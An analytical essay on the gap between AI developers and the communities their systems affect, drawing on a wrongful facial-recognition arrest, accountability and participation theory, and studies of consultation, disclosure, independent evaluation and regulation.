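# The oversight deficit between AI developers and affected communities, and the institutions that can bridge it

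## What the oversight deficit is and what a bridge has to do

The oversight deficit in artificial intelligence (AI) is the gap between how much affected people and outsiders need to scrutinise AI systems and how much they can. A few companies build the most widely used systems, and many of the people whose lives those systems change cannot inspect them, question their makers or get a decision reversed. A bridging institution is a standing body or procedure, such as a complaints office or an outside auditor, that carries information, demands and judgements between developers and affected communities.

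In July 2025 officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, over bank frauds in and around Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. The lead came from Clearview AI, a company whose face-recognition software searches billions of photos scraped from the internet. Lipps spent more than five months in jail before the charges were dismissed because of bank records that placed her in Tennessee, according to *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes* (Sottile, 2026). She had never chosen the software and had no way to question it. Even the Fargo police chief, whose detectives had acted on its output, said of the system, "we don't know how it's run or how it's overseen."

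### Who stands on each side

Clearview AI is the developer, the organisation that builds or trains the system. The police department of West Fargo, a separate city next door, is the deployer because it bought the software and used it. Fargo's police came close to being a second deployer when they relied on the match. Lipps belongs to an affected community, a group whose lives, work, data or surroundings an AI system changes, whether or not they use it. Outside stakeholders are people or bodies with a legitimate interest in a system but no position in the company, such as a journalist, a union or a regulator.

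The users in this case were police investigators, not Lipps or the people whose photographs fill Clearview's database. A person can also be affected without any contact with the software. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) counts fights over where to build data centres, alongside disputes about policing tools, among the sources of organised public resistance to AI. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) define a company's public stakeholders to include those who are affected by its products or depend on them, and note that for a general-purpose model this group keeps changing as new uses appear. A developer that surveys its customers will reach many of these people only by chance.

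Deployers can lack information too. Fargo's chief said his department's leadership had not known of West Fargo's purchase. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Sottile that police agencies are adopting such tools so fast that they have only "vendor promises" to rely on. So the deficit can have layers, with a deployer unable to check the developer and an affected person unable to check either.

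### Oversight needed minus oversight achieved

"Oversight deficit" is a descriptive label, not a term specific to one author. It is close in meaning to "accountability gap", which usually means that nobody answers for a harm, and to "democratic deficit". *From technology to democracy recalibrating AI governance* applies "democratic deficit" to the European Union's AI Act, under which technical standards and voluntary codes written largely by experts help decide which values govern AI systems.

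A more exact formulation comes from work on a different problem. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, ask whether AI companies that hand their own research over to AI systems can still keep watch on it. An actor has oversight, in their definition, to the extent that it understands a process and exercises informed control over it. The "oversight gap" is then the oversight needed minus the oversight achieved. Their object is the research process. The same subtraction works if affected people and outside stakeholders do the overseeing, and if what they oversee is an AI system together with the organisations that build and use it:

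oversight deficit = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Chan and colleagues also separate the oversight achieved from the capacity for it, by which they mean expertise, staff and tools. An organisation may have the capacity and leave it idle, because oversight costs money or because someone is careless. Writing N for the oversight needed, C for capacity and A for the oversight achieved, the deficit splits in two:

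N − A = (N − C) + (C − A)

Oversight can be missing because nobody has the means to carry it out, or because somebody who could have carried it out did not. The failure in Fargo was partly of the second kind. North Dakota runs an intelligence centre with certified training in facial recognition, but the detectives never sent it the surveillance photos. Lipps, in a cell a thousand miles away, lacked the means. Training and discipline might have corrected the detectives' failure, but they would not have given her the means to carry out oversight herself.

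None of these quantities has an agreed unit, and people will disagree about how much oversight is enough, since oversight costs money and slows work. Chan and colleagues avoid that dispute by tracking changes in the need for oversight instead of its absolute level. The formula is likewise best used to judge whether the deficit is growing.

Faster releases raise the need for oversight because there are more decisions to review each month, and they can also reduce the oversight achieved because hurried reviewers miss things. Wider use raises the need too. When West Fargo bought its software, a woman in Tennessee became one of the people it could wrongly identify, but no one gained any power to check it. If developers disclose less, outside capacity falls even when the number of outside experts stays the same. Systems that make fewer errors need less oversight, and better tools or more money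 for outside examiners raise capacity. More capacity leads to more oversight only if someone gives the examiners access and acts on what they find.

### Accountability as a relation

Subtraction gives the size of the problem but not what would count as solving it. The most useful account for that is *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which predates the current AI industry. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wanted to establish whether the European Union had "accountability deficits", but found the word accountability too vague to settle the matter. He therefore narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, parliament, audit office or journalist, can pose questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

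This definition excludes much of what is called accountability. Publishing documents does not meet it, because no particular forum is guaranteed to examine them. Neither does consultation, which gathers opinions before a decision but requires nobody to justify the decision afterwards. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, even if they are never imposed, and they can be indirect. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish an agency can still expose it to a parliament that can. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies this scheme to AI and adds a final step, correcting the system, since the purpose of looking back, Kun argues, is to improve later conduct.

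A four-part test for any bridge follows from this relation, with some adjustment:

1. Information: can affected people learn that a system is in use, what it did and on what grounds?
2. Voice: can they put questions and objections to someone who has to respond?
3. Independent judgement: does someone whom the developer or deployer does not control assess the answer?
4. Consequence: can that assessment change the system, the decision or the position of those responsible?

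In Bovens's account, the forum asks the questions, and the forum may be a regulator who has never met an affected person, so the test adds voice as a separate requirement. It requires independence because a company can create its own forum and choose the members. It also counts procedures that operate before a system is in use, which Bovens would classify as participation, as long as they too can change something.

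Information came late in Lipps's case. She did not know of the warrant until her arrest, two weeks after a judge had signed it. The public did not learn how a photograph had led to the warrant until March 2026. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports the chief's explanation that West Fargo had run the picture on a fake identity card through its software, and that Fargo's detectives had wrongly assumed it had also run the surveillance photos. The chief had learned this only the week before.

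She gained a voice only late in the case. Fargo's police did not interview her until well after her extradition, and the evidence that freed her surfaced once she had a lawyer in North Dakota. She got independent judgement of a sort, since one judge's signature put her in jail and a judge later agreed to the dismissal, but neither decision involved examining the software.

Fargo banned the use of other departments' facial recognition and ordered a monthly internal review of all matches. The dismissal left prosecutors free to refile the charges, and the chief apologised to the community but not to Lipps. In September 2026 her lawyer was still waiting for the city to state that she had no part in the frauds, according to *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026). Her $10 million suit names the city and one detective as defendants, but not Clearview.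 European regulators had already fined Clearview more than 100 million euros, and the company ignored the fines, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*.

The software was only part of the cause. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) notes that, according to her own complaint, Lipps spent part of her time in the Tennessee jail for alleged probation violations in unrelated matters. The legal information site FindLaw adds that prosecutors sought the warrant and a judge approved it, which makes it hard to say who should be held accountable. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. The remedies he describes include holding the organisation accountable as a whole and holding each official accountable for their own part. Lipps's suit tries both, but neither holds a supplier accountable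 if the suit doesn't name it.

### Why consultation can leave power where it was

When people complain that they have too little say, developers and public agencies often respond by asking them what they think. The standard tool for judging such exercises is Arnstein's (1969) *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which came out of American urban policy of the 1960s and ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. Manipulation and therapy are at the bottom, where officials try to persuade or "cure" the public. Informing, consultation and placation are in the middle. Arnstein called these tokenism, because people may hear and be heard but someone else keeps the right to decide. Partnership, delegated power and citizen control are at the top.

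Her examples show the difference between being consulted and being able to stop a plan. At a meeting in New Haven, officials told 300 residents that their attendance was participation in planning, then asked for a show of hands on whether they favoured a health clinic, but gave them no power to stop anything. In Philadelphia, residents rejected an application that the city had written without them and replaced the section on their own role. They won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own staff, and the right to hold up any plan until the city had negotiated with them over their objections, although the city council kept a final veto.

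Consultation sometimes changes decisions. Planners in Denver had meant to teach poor residents to be better consumers. The residents told them that the overpriced local shops also gave credit and cashed cheques, and the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead. But this happened because the planners were willing to listen. If they hadn't been, the residents would have had no recourse.

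Much the same is true of AI. *Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) places current practice at informing or consultation at best. Cohen and Suzor observe that when a company runs the exercise, it chooses the questions and can reject the answers. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* describes public-sector participation as very good at documenting what communities say but poor at letting it constrain anyone. In terms of the formula, this kind of consultation improves the developer's knowledge of the public but gives the public little more oversight of the developer.

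The ladder has limits, and Arnstein listed several herself. It treats "citizens" and "powerholders" as two blocs when both are full of factions, and it leaves out the obstacles to climbing, from racism to a poor neighbourhood's lack of money and organisation. It also measures only public participation. Lipps needed someone independent to look at the match in July instead of December, and a court can do that without involving the public or giving her a seat on Clearview's board.

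### Whether elected government already suffices

If courts can judge and legislatures can make rules, sceptics can fairly ask why anyone should build new bodies. In *Against Democratizing AI*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation meets no real demand for legitimacy, overlaps with existing governance, and uses so many resources that it creates injustices of its own. The objection about resources is serious. Arnstein found residents of poor neighbourhoods attending three to five planning meetings a week, mostly to little effect.

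A panel recruited by a company also lacks the mandate of a city council. Voters cannot remove it, and its members have no obvious authority to speak for people who did not take part. Writers who favour participation concede this. *Power to the People?* (2022) argues that exercises convened by private actors "cannot stand in for democratic politics", least of all where the coercive enforcement of law is at stake, as in the Fargo case. *Democratising AI* (2023) likewise sees merit in using existing democratic structures rather than reinventing them.

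Courts and legislatures often lack the information they need and tend to act late. A court weighs what the parties present. The American Civil Liberties Union, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, describes a woman who spent six months in jail after Maryland police relied on a false face-recognition result and, by its account, concealed that reliance from the court. The organisation was acting on her behalf, so this is one side's version, but if it is right, the judge had no chance to ask about the software. Legislatures have a related difficulty. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* argues that the technology's complexity, speed and range of effects make it poorly suited to centralised rules written by non-expert lawmakers. Lipps's case illustrates the delay, since she filed her suit fourteen months after her arrest.

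Representation can also fail in simpler ways. Arnstein challenges the claim that city councils speak for their communities by quoting Adam Walinsky on Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York district of 450,000 people that received no urban renewal money in the programme's first fifteen years. Elected bodies also represent only their own jurisdictions, as *Democratising AI* acknowledges, so someone abroad who is harmed by an American AI system has no vote over those who regulate its developer.

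*The urban right to AI* (2026) responds to the objection about cost by arguing that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure, and that the cost of consulting on AI should be compared with the cost of a harmful deployment. This is persuasive for a police face-recognition system but much less so for a spelling checker, so the paper proposes scaling the effort to the risk.

If courts and legislatures are ill-informed and slow, that is a good reason to inform them sooner, but a weaker reason to set up bodies that decide in their place. Bovens describes a middle form, in which audit offices and ombudsmen have little power to compel an agency but report to a minister or parliament that can. Such a body supplements elected government and relies on its mandate.

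The United Nations convention on discrimination against women offers a working example from outside AI. Its committee reviews each country's record, and non-governmental groups can file "shadow reports" to fill gaps in the official report. Nadesan (2023), in *Friction and AI Governance*, credits much of the system's usefulness to an intermediary, International Women's Rights Action Watch. It started with a newsletter explaining the procedure to local groups, then helped them write reports and booked their flights to Geneva. Nadesan gives no measure of how much women's lives improved as a result, so the case is better evidence that local groups gained access to the review than that their access helped women. The intermediary needed no mandate to judge governments, because the committee did the judging and governments had agreed to the treaty. A body that wants to bind an AI developer itself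 has a harder task, because it needs a statute, contract or vote that gives it the right to do so.

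## Measuring the gap between developers and the people affected

Oversight has no agreed unit, so researchers have to estimate the deficit from indicators. Four useful ones are whom developers consult, what they disclose, who evaluates their systems, and who has the authority to act on the results. These correspond roughly to voice, information, independent judgement and consequence in the four-part test. Each has been examined in at least one recent study, but the studies cover different systems and countries, and their numbers cannot be combined into a single score.

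### Whom developers consult

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) has the best figures on consultation. Kallina, Bohné and Singh surveyed 130 people working on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Respondents answered most questions about one specific system they had worked on, so their answers should reflect what they did more than what they intended. Of the respondents, 58% had involved typical end-users and 23% outside experts in the field. Only 11% had involved affected non-users, although 32% said their system affected such people. Only 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it.

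It is tempting to divide 11 by 32 and conclude that about a third of the teams that knew they affected non-users had consulted them. That would be wrong, because some of the 11% had reported no effect on non-users at all. A breakdown in the paper's appendix makes it possible to recover the actual numbers of respondents:

| Group | Expected an effect on the group | Of these, involved the group | Involved it without expecting an effect |
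|---|---|---|---|
| End-users | 97 | 60 (62%) | 15 of 33 (45%) |
| Affected non-users | 42 | 6 (14%) | 8 of 88 (9%) |
| General public | 37 | 3 (8%) | 2 of 93 (2%) |

The correct figure for non-users is therefore about one in seven. Eight respondents involved non-users without expecting any effect on them. These respondents may have asked and been reassured, or read the question loosely.

Kallina and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in any row and concluded that involvement was independent of impact, but the data do not support quite so strong a conclusion. In all three rows, respondents who expected an effect were more likely to involve the group, and with only six and eight cases to compare, the test could easily miss a moderate difference. The 95% confidence interval around 14% would run from about 7% to 28% if the 42 respondents were a random sample, but they were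 not. Most of the 130 came from Prolific, a paid online panel, and 84% lived in Europe. The invitation also mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who favour it, so consultation of non-users across the industry may well be rarer than the survey suggests.

The 32% is also the developers' own estimate. A team that never thinks about the strangers its face-recognition software might misidentify will report no affected non-users, and so no failure to consult them. The survey counts involvement of any kind, and the most common methods were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), which usually come after the main decisions. None of the ten interviewees described deciding a system's purpose together with its users or affected non-users. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about bad press.

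*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies published up to August 2025. It finds that practitioners have begun to engage outsiders, though often with friction. The outsiders it mentions are data annotators, end-users and domain experts, who help to make the product or use it. About 80% of the studies had participants from the United States, and only nine had any from Asia. Every study drew on industry practitioners, so the review is a better guide to how developers see consultation than to what the people consulted gained from it. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research.

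Outside industry, affected people are sometimes involved much earlier. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 AI projects, mainly public, civic and humanitarian, in which affected people, their representatives or frontline staff had a documented way to influence decisions. These people helped define the problem in 85 projects and took part in governance in 72. Only 16 projects involved them in training the model, and only nine in developing it. It is therefore feasible to involve people at the outset, when commercial teams mostly leave the decisions to management. How common this is remains unknown, because the catalogue includes only projects with documented influence, and the searches behind it relied mainly on English and German web pages. Mushkani warns against treating it as a census.

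### What developers disclose

The standard measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have published since 2023. A foundation model is a large model that others can use to build many different products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use and effects. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two scorers judged each answer independently and agreed in 89% of cases. The companies could then contest their scores, after which the average score was almost ten points higher.

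The final average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed the least about inputs, earning an average of 9.2 of 34 points, compared with 17.8 of 36 for use and effects. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned three points or fewer for inputs, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

These scores are more useful to a regulator or journalist than to someone in Angela Lipps's position. They describe a company's flagship model, and a company could score well without anyone in Tennessee learning which software a police department in North Dakota had bought. One indicator covers the company's five largest government contracts, and another covers a summary of user feedback. But the 2025 edition replaced earlier indicators on whether a company justifies its enforcement decisions to users and lets them appeal. A company can also earn a point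 by explaining that a supplier holds the information, which is reasonable in an index of candour but leaves the public no better informed about matters such as a model's energy use.

### Who evaluates

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) compares the reports that developers publish when they release a model with evaluations that appear later. It covers 186 release reports and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. It scores each one from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result in context) on seven kinds of social impact: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

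Developers' reports averaged 0.77 for detail and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Third parties do seem to report in more detail, but the method exaggerates the difference. A release report that never mentions bias gets a zero for bias. The third-party evaluations came from searches for evaluations of topics such as bias and privacy, so research groups that ignored those topics don't lower the average. Reuel and colleagues also scored only how detailed the reporting was, not whether the methods were sound.

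The findings on labour are more troubling, because outsiders have no reliable way to learn how many labellers a company used, or in which countries, unless the company discloses it. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8%) covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and third parties published almost nothing on the subject either. Environmental impact presents a similar problem. An interviewee from a for-profit developer explained that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad" and therefore report nothing.

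A group can take part in an evaluation without being able to carry one out. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) distinguishes the power to decide what to test and how (authority over design) from control of the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test needs (authority over infrastructure). It covers twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests run by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In one of the joint tests, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record of it running a model itself. Automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so some of the people best placed to notice the errors had little control over the scoring.

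The African projects that controlled only the design achieved partial independence at most. Two others, one by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI and one at South African universities, also controlled their infrastructure and achieved a high degree of independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. National wealth alone does not explain the result, since Canada's role in the joint tests was close to Kenya's, though the records do not establish whether either country wanted a larger role. A country in this position still lacks some of the capacity for oversight, and an invitation to the next joint test will not provide it.

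In much of the world, very few audits of AI systems already in use have been published. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, though it is often unclear whether they are still running. The two figures cover different regions, so they do not give an audit rate, but any plausible rate would be low.

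The paper's publisher, the Eticas Foundation, has an interest in the matter because it carried out much of the work counted, and the paper recommends that funders require independent evaluation. One of Eticas's own audits also shows what a count of published audits leaves out. In March 2020 it delivered an audit of a national child-welfare system in Latin America that scored 3.9 million children for risk. The auditors found that, in practice, the system detected poverty. The full report has never been published. An anonymised account of the findings appeared six years later, and the families got no information they could use.

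### Who has authority to act

An evaluator who finds a fault still needs somebody who can order a change. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines places that have no frontier developer, meaning a company building the most capable models, but still have to govern those models. The sample includes the European Union, the United Kingdom, India, Brazil and Kenya. The researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and proposals published up to 30 July 2026 and classified individual provisions under four headings: assessment of systemic risk, evaluation and verification, prohibitions, and the reporting of serious incidents. They also recorded when a completed search found no provisions.

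Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the sample have provisions under at least three of the headings, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to have their models evaluated, and almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on its findings.

Like the audit offices that Bovens describes, an AI evaluation body could do without enforcement powers if its findings went to a regulator that had to respond. Counting provisions does not show whether this happens, and it gives a minor duty the same weight as a ban.

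The survey also leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. It therefore omits California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law that imposes duties on frontier developers. It excludes court rulings and defence, and covers only rules aimed at general-purpose AI. Older and broader laws can still apply to AI companies, but even regulators with binding authority may fail to enforce them, as when Clearview ignored its European fines.

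### What opinion polls can add

People who call for more oversight often cite polls. Nonprofit Quarterly reports research in which 43% of American adults expected AI to affect them negatively, while only 15% of experts thought it could harm them personally. In the same article, Jeff Le, a former deputy cabinet secretary of California, points to surveys showing public support for more governance of AI. The article does not name the pollsters or give the wording of the questions. The 43% figure also measures worry, not support for oversight, since someone who expects to lose a job to AI may want retraining or a tax on the employer but have no view on audits.

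Even a large majority for stricter oversight would not be evidence of a deficit. Few people know what tests a developer has run or which regulator is responsible, so they may demand checks that already exist or fail to demand ones that are missing. A pollster who called Lipps in June 2025 would not have learned that West Fargo's use of Clearview needed closer supervision. Polls are better evidence of whether voters would support and pay for a bridging institution.

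### Whether the gap is widening

Ana Patricia Muñoz, who directs the International Budget Partnership, argued in Nonprofit Quarterly that AI development has far outpaced public oversight. Even if she is right, the gap may no longer be growing. Showing that it is growing requires measuring the same thing at two or more points in time.

Nobody has tracked consultation over time. Kallina and colleagues ran their survey once, and Mushkani cautions that the starting dates in the catalogue are not a complete history of the field. The number of studies in the review by Deng and colleagues rose from two in 2019 to 49 in 2024, but this shows only that more researchers were studying industry practice. Nobody has tracked legal authority over time either, though it has probably grown, since the EU's AI Act dates from 2024 and California's law from 2025.

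The transparency index has three editions, with average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. A summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) is titled *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, which is the natural conclusion from the latest scores, though its text mentions that the criteria changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made several of the others stricter. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI's fell by 14 points, but these comparisons are based on largely different questions. The earlier rise in the average was also partly due to a change in method, because companies could publish new information in the reports they submitted in 2024, whereas the team had used only information that was already public in 2023.

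Two details in the index are easier to interpret. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies have also become less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 that the team contacted submitted reports, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. The stricter questions may have discouraged some of them. Comparing scores on only the nine unchanged indicators would be fair but narrow.

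Reuel and colleagues have a longer series, and they applied one scoring guide throughout. Combining their quarterly averages for release reports into yearly ones, weighted by the number of models, gives these scores out of 3:

| Year of release | Models | All seven impacts | Environmental cost | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 1.71 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
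| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.57 |

Reporting on environmental impact has fallen sharply, and reporting on bias fell until 2024 and then levelled off. Part of the decline may be due to new developers that never reported much. But Reuel and colleagues also found that Meta, Google and Anthropic reported less often and in less detail across successive releases, which newcomers cannot explain. In the most recent quarter, July to September 2025, the eleven models released averaged 0.66, up from 0.28 the quarter before, and their score for bias more than tripled. Eleven models are too few to establish a recovery, but they are a reason not to assume the decline will continue.

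Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that the gap in outside evaluation is growing in the regions they studied. Of the 234 Latin American algorithms, 60% date from the past four years, which suggests that the need for evaluation has grown, but they give no yearly count of audits for comparison. Recorded harm is also rising. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, which lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, although better reporting could explain some of the increase.

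If the need for oversight is growing while developers publish less about their systems' social impacts, the information deficit is probably widening. No comparable evidence exists for the deficit in voice, but it would not be hard to collect. The median respondent to the survey by Kallina and colleagues finished in 22 minutes, and asking the same questions every year would show a trend.

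## Identifying affected people and consulting them before a system is used

Few of the developers whom Kallina, Bohné and Singh surveyed had involved the non-users they expected to affect. To do better, a deployer has to find out who those people are and ask them before it signs a contract. An impact assessment, a documented study of whom a system may harm and how, can help with both if the work happens in the right order:

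1. Describe the decision that the system will influence, and justify using AI for it at all.
2. List everyone whom that decision touches at each step, including people who never use the system.
3. Rank the possible harms by how severe they are and how hard they are to reverse.
4. Choose who will speak for each group.
5. Consult them while the organisation can still refuse or abandon the system.
6. Publish what they said, what changed as a result, and why the rest did not.

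Teams easily skip asking whether to build an AI system at all, because rules for AI tend to assume that somebody will build it. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (Hollanek, Pi and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that requires a team to define its problem, show that AI is a better answer than the alternatives, and involve outsiders from the idea stage onwards. Hollanek and colleagues leave their user testing to later papers, so it is unclear whether the toolkit changes what companies build.

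In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, an algorithm to flag welfare applications for investigation. Until then, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a caseworker read every application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first reading. A list of the people it affected would include applicants and their partners and children, who also live with a late payment or a surprise visit. It would also include the caseworkers and the people in the 3,400 past investigations on which the city trained the algorithm. Only the city staff on this list would be users in the ordinary sense.

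Deployers need to judge how severe a harm is separately from whether it can be reversed. A week's delay in payment is minor for someone with savings and severe for someone without, but in both cases the city can still pay. It cannot undo a visit to someone's home or an eviction for unpaid rent. A complaints procedure can deal with many of the harms that money or a correction will put right, but deployers have to prevent the irreversible ones, even if they are rare.

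Timing largely determines whether consultation can change anything. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* recounts that Detroit police acquired facial recognition in 2017 under a contract that had neither public input nor the city council's approval. When residents testified against it in 2020, refusal meant taking away a tool the police already used, and the council extended the contract. In Oakland, California, an agency that wants surveillance technology must first make the case for it. The city council may approve the technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and determining that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs.

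*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* recommends that, along with the number of meetings held, agencies publish dissenting testimony and any demands not to deploy the system, which official records of consultation tend to leave out.

### Where the list of affected people should end

The second step relies on the affected-interests principle, the idea from democratic theory that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under this principle, Angela Lipps had a claim to be heard about West Fargo's face-recognition software, although she had no vote there.

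Taken literally, though, the principle includes almost everybody. Smart Check affected taxpayers, landlords waiting for rent, and people who might not apply for benefits if they feared an investigation. The principle is also circular, because who is affected depends on which options are under discussion, and somebody has to choose those options before anyone can list the people affected. A decision about which variables Smart Check should use mainly affects applicants, but a decision about whether to spend the money on an algorithm or on more caseworkers also affects job-seekers and people who need help but have never applied. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A group cannot vote on who belongs to it without first knowing who may vote.

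One response is to count only people subject to the decision-maker's authority. This gives a much shorter list, which includes every welfare applicant but no landlords. But it also leaves out people who live beside a noisy data centre, because nobody there is deciding anything about them in particular. Another response is to keep the wide principle and give people a say in proportion to what they stand to lose. Smart Check cost each resident of Amsterdam less than a euro, while an applicant it wrongly flagged might wait longer for money to live on. Proportionality suits consultation better than voting, because a deployer can hold three meetings with applicants and invite written comments from everybody else.

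Neither response removes the circularity, since the deployer still writes the first draft of the list of affected people. The deployer can publish that draft with its reasons for leaving groups out, let people ask to be added, and revise the list when the use changes. A developer of a general-purpose model can't do this well for uses it hasn't foreseen, so much of the work falls to whoever deploys the model for a particular decision.

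### Choosing who speaks

Most affected people will never attend a meeting, so somebody has to speak for them. Possible representatives differ in their mandate, knowledge, cost and vulnerability to capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees.

| Spokesperson | Mandate | Knowledge | Cost | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals with direct experience | Speak only for themselves | How decisions go wrong in practice; usually little about the software | Fees, travel, childcare and time to learn | Low at first, higher if a deployer keeps inviting the same agreeable people |
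| Organisations | From their members, if they have members and ask them | Patterns across many cases, sometimes legal or technical skill | Low for the deployer, often high for the organisation | High if they depend on the deployer for money or access |
| Appointed representatives | From whoever appoints them | Grows with training and repeated cases | High: recruitment, training, pay and support | High if the deployer appoints them, lower if an outside body does |

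Whom to consult depends on the question. Someone who has just applied for welfare is the best judge of whether a form leads to honest mistakes. An organisation that answers to its members and is independent enough to walk out should be asked whether the system should exist at all. Appointed representatives are most useful where similar technical decisions recur. A lottery among all residents would select few people on welfare.

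Amsterdam's Participation Council had up to 15 members, including both benefits recipients and representatives of interest groups, and it could advise the city without being asked. One member, Anke van der Vliet, had helped found Women on Welfare in the late 1970s. She could therefore draw on decades of other people's cases, which a randomly chosen applicant could not have done. But such a body needs the city's continued support, and the council ceased to exist in 2024.

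Anna Lenhart's memo *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that the United States have a permanent corps of appointed representatives for "decision subjects". These are people about whom an AI system helps to make a decision, such as whether they get a job, a housing voucher or bail. The proposal is modeled on the Patient Representative Program of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has about three decades of experience involving patients. The FDA recruits and trains patients, who then take part in decisions on how to design a clinical trial, which outcomes to measure, how to weigh risks against benefits and what a label should say.

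Lenhart suggests starting in two federal agencies. When the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, buys AI systems for consequential decisions, it would include the people subject to those decisions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would involve them in writing standards. Congress could add similar programmes to future laws.

Procurement is a good place to begin because an agency can still decide not to buy. The comparison with drugs is weaker elsewhere. Patients with a serious illness usually want a treatment to exist and argue about its risks, whereas a welfare applicant may gain nothing from a fraud detector. The FDA can also keep a drug off the market, while a representative who improves a voluntary standard cannot be sure that anyone will follow it. The purchasing pilot would not cover private employers and landlords, who make many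 of the decisions the memo describes. The memo acknowledges that participation can become merely symbolic, and that the FDA's programme has faced problems with access and exploitation.

### Allegheny County: service providers in place of families

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used its Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone calls the child-welfare hotline to allege maltreatment, the tool scores the family's risk, and staff decide whether to investigate.

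The county said it consulted widely. In its 2019 FAQ, quoted in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, it called community engagement "a priority for the County throughout the project" and mentioned six meetings about the tool, three of them early on. The county also obtained an external ethical review and separate evaluations of the process and its impact, and described all of this as a model of responsible AI governance.

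The 2026 analysis covers 22 documents from three places, including eight about Allegheny. Those eight list county staff and managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family-court judge as participants. Parents and children appear only as the subjects of data. The county used the word "community" for service providers, who in effect stood in for the families they served.

Service providers and caseworkers were worth consulting. Independent research from 2022, cited in the same analysis, found that the algorithm alone produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in how often the county took up reports, and that workers using their own judgement reduced it to 9%. But staff and providers are not subject to the tool, and they may depend on the county for their salaries or contracts. At the community meetings, people discussed whether the tool would collect new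 data about families, and presenters said it used only data the county already held. None of the official documents mention a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of maltreatment. Families raised it in academic research published in 2019. One of the researchers had co-written the tool's development report, so the objection reached someone close to the design, but three years after the launch.

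*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* traces the omission to procurement. In 2014 the county invited bids for "decision support tools", so a parent's proposal to spend the money on direct help for families would have fallen outside the tender. The ethical review, which kept to the same terms, found significant ethical issues in *not* using the most accurate measure of risk, but did not consider whether signs of poverty should count towards that risk.

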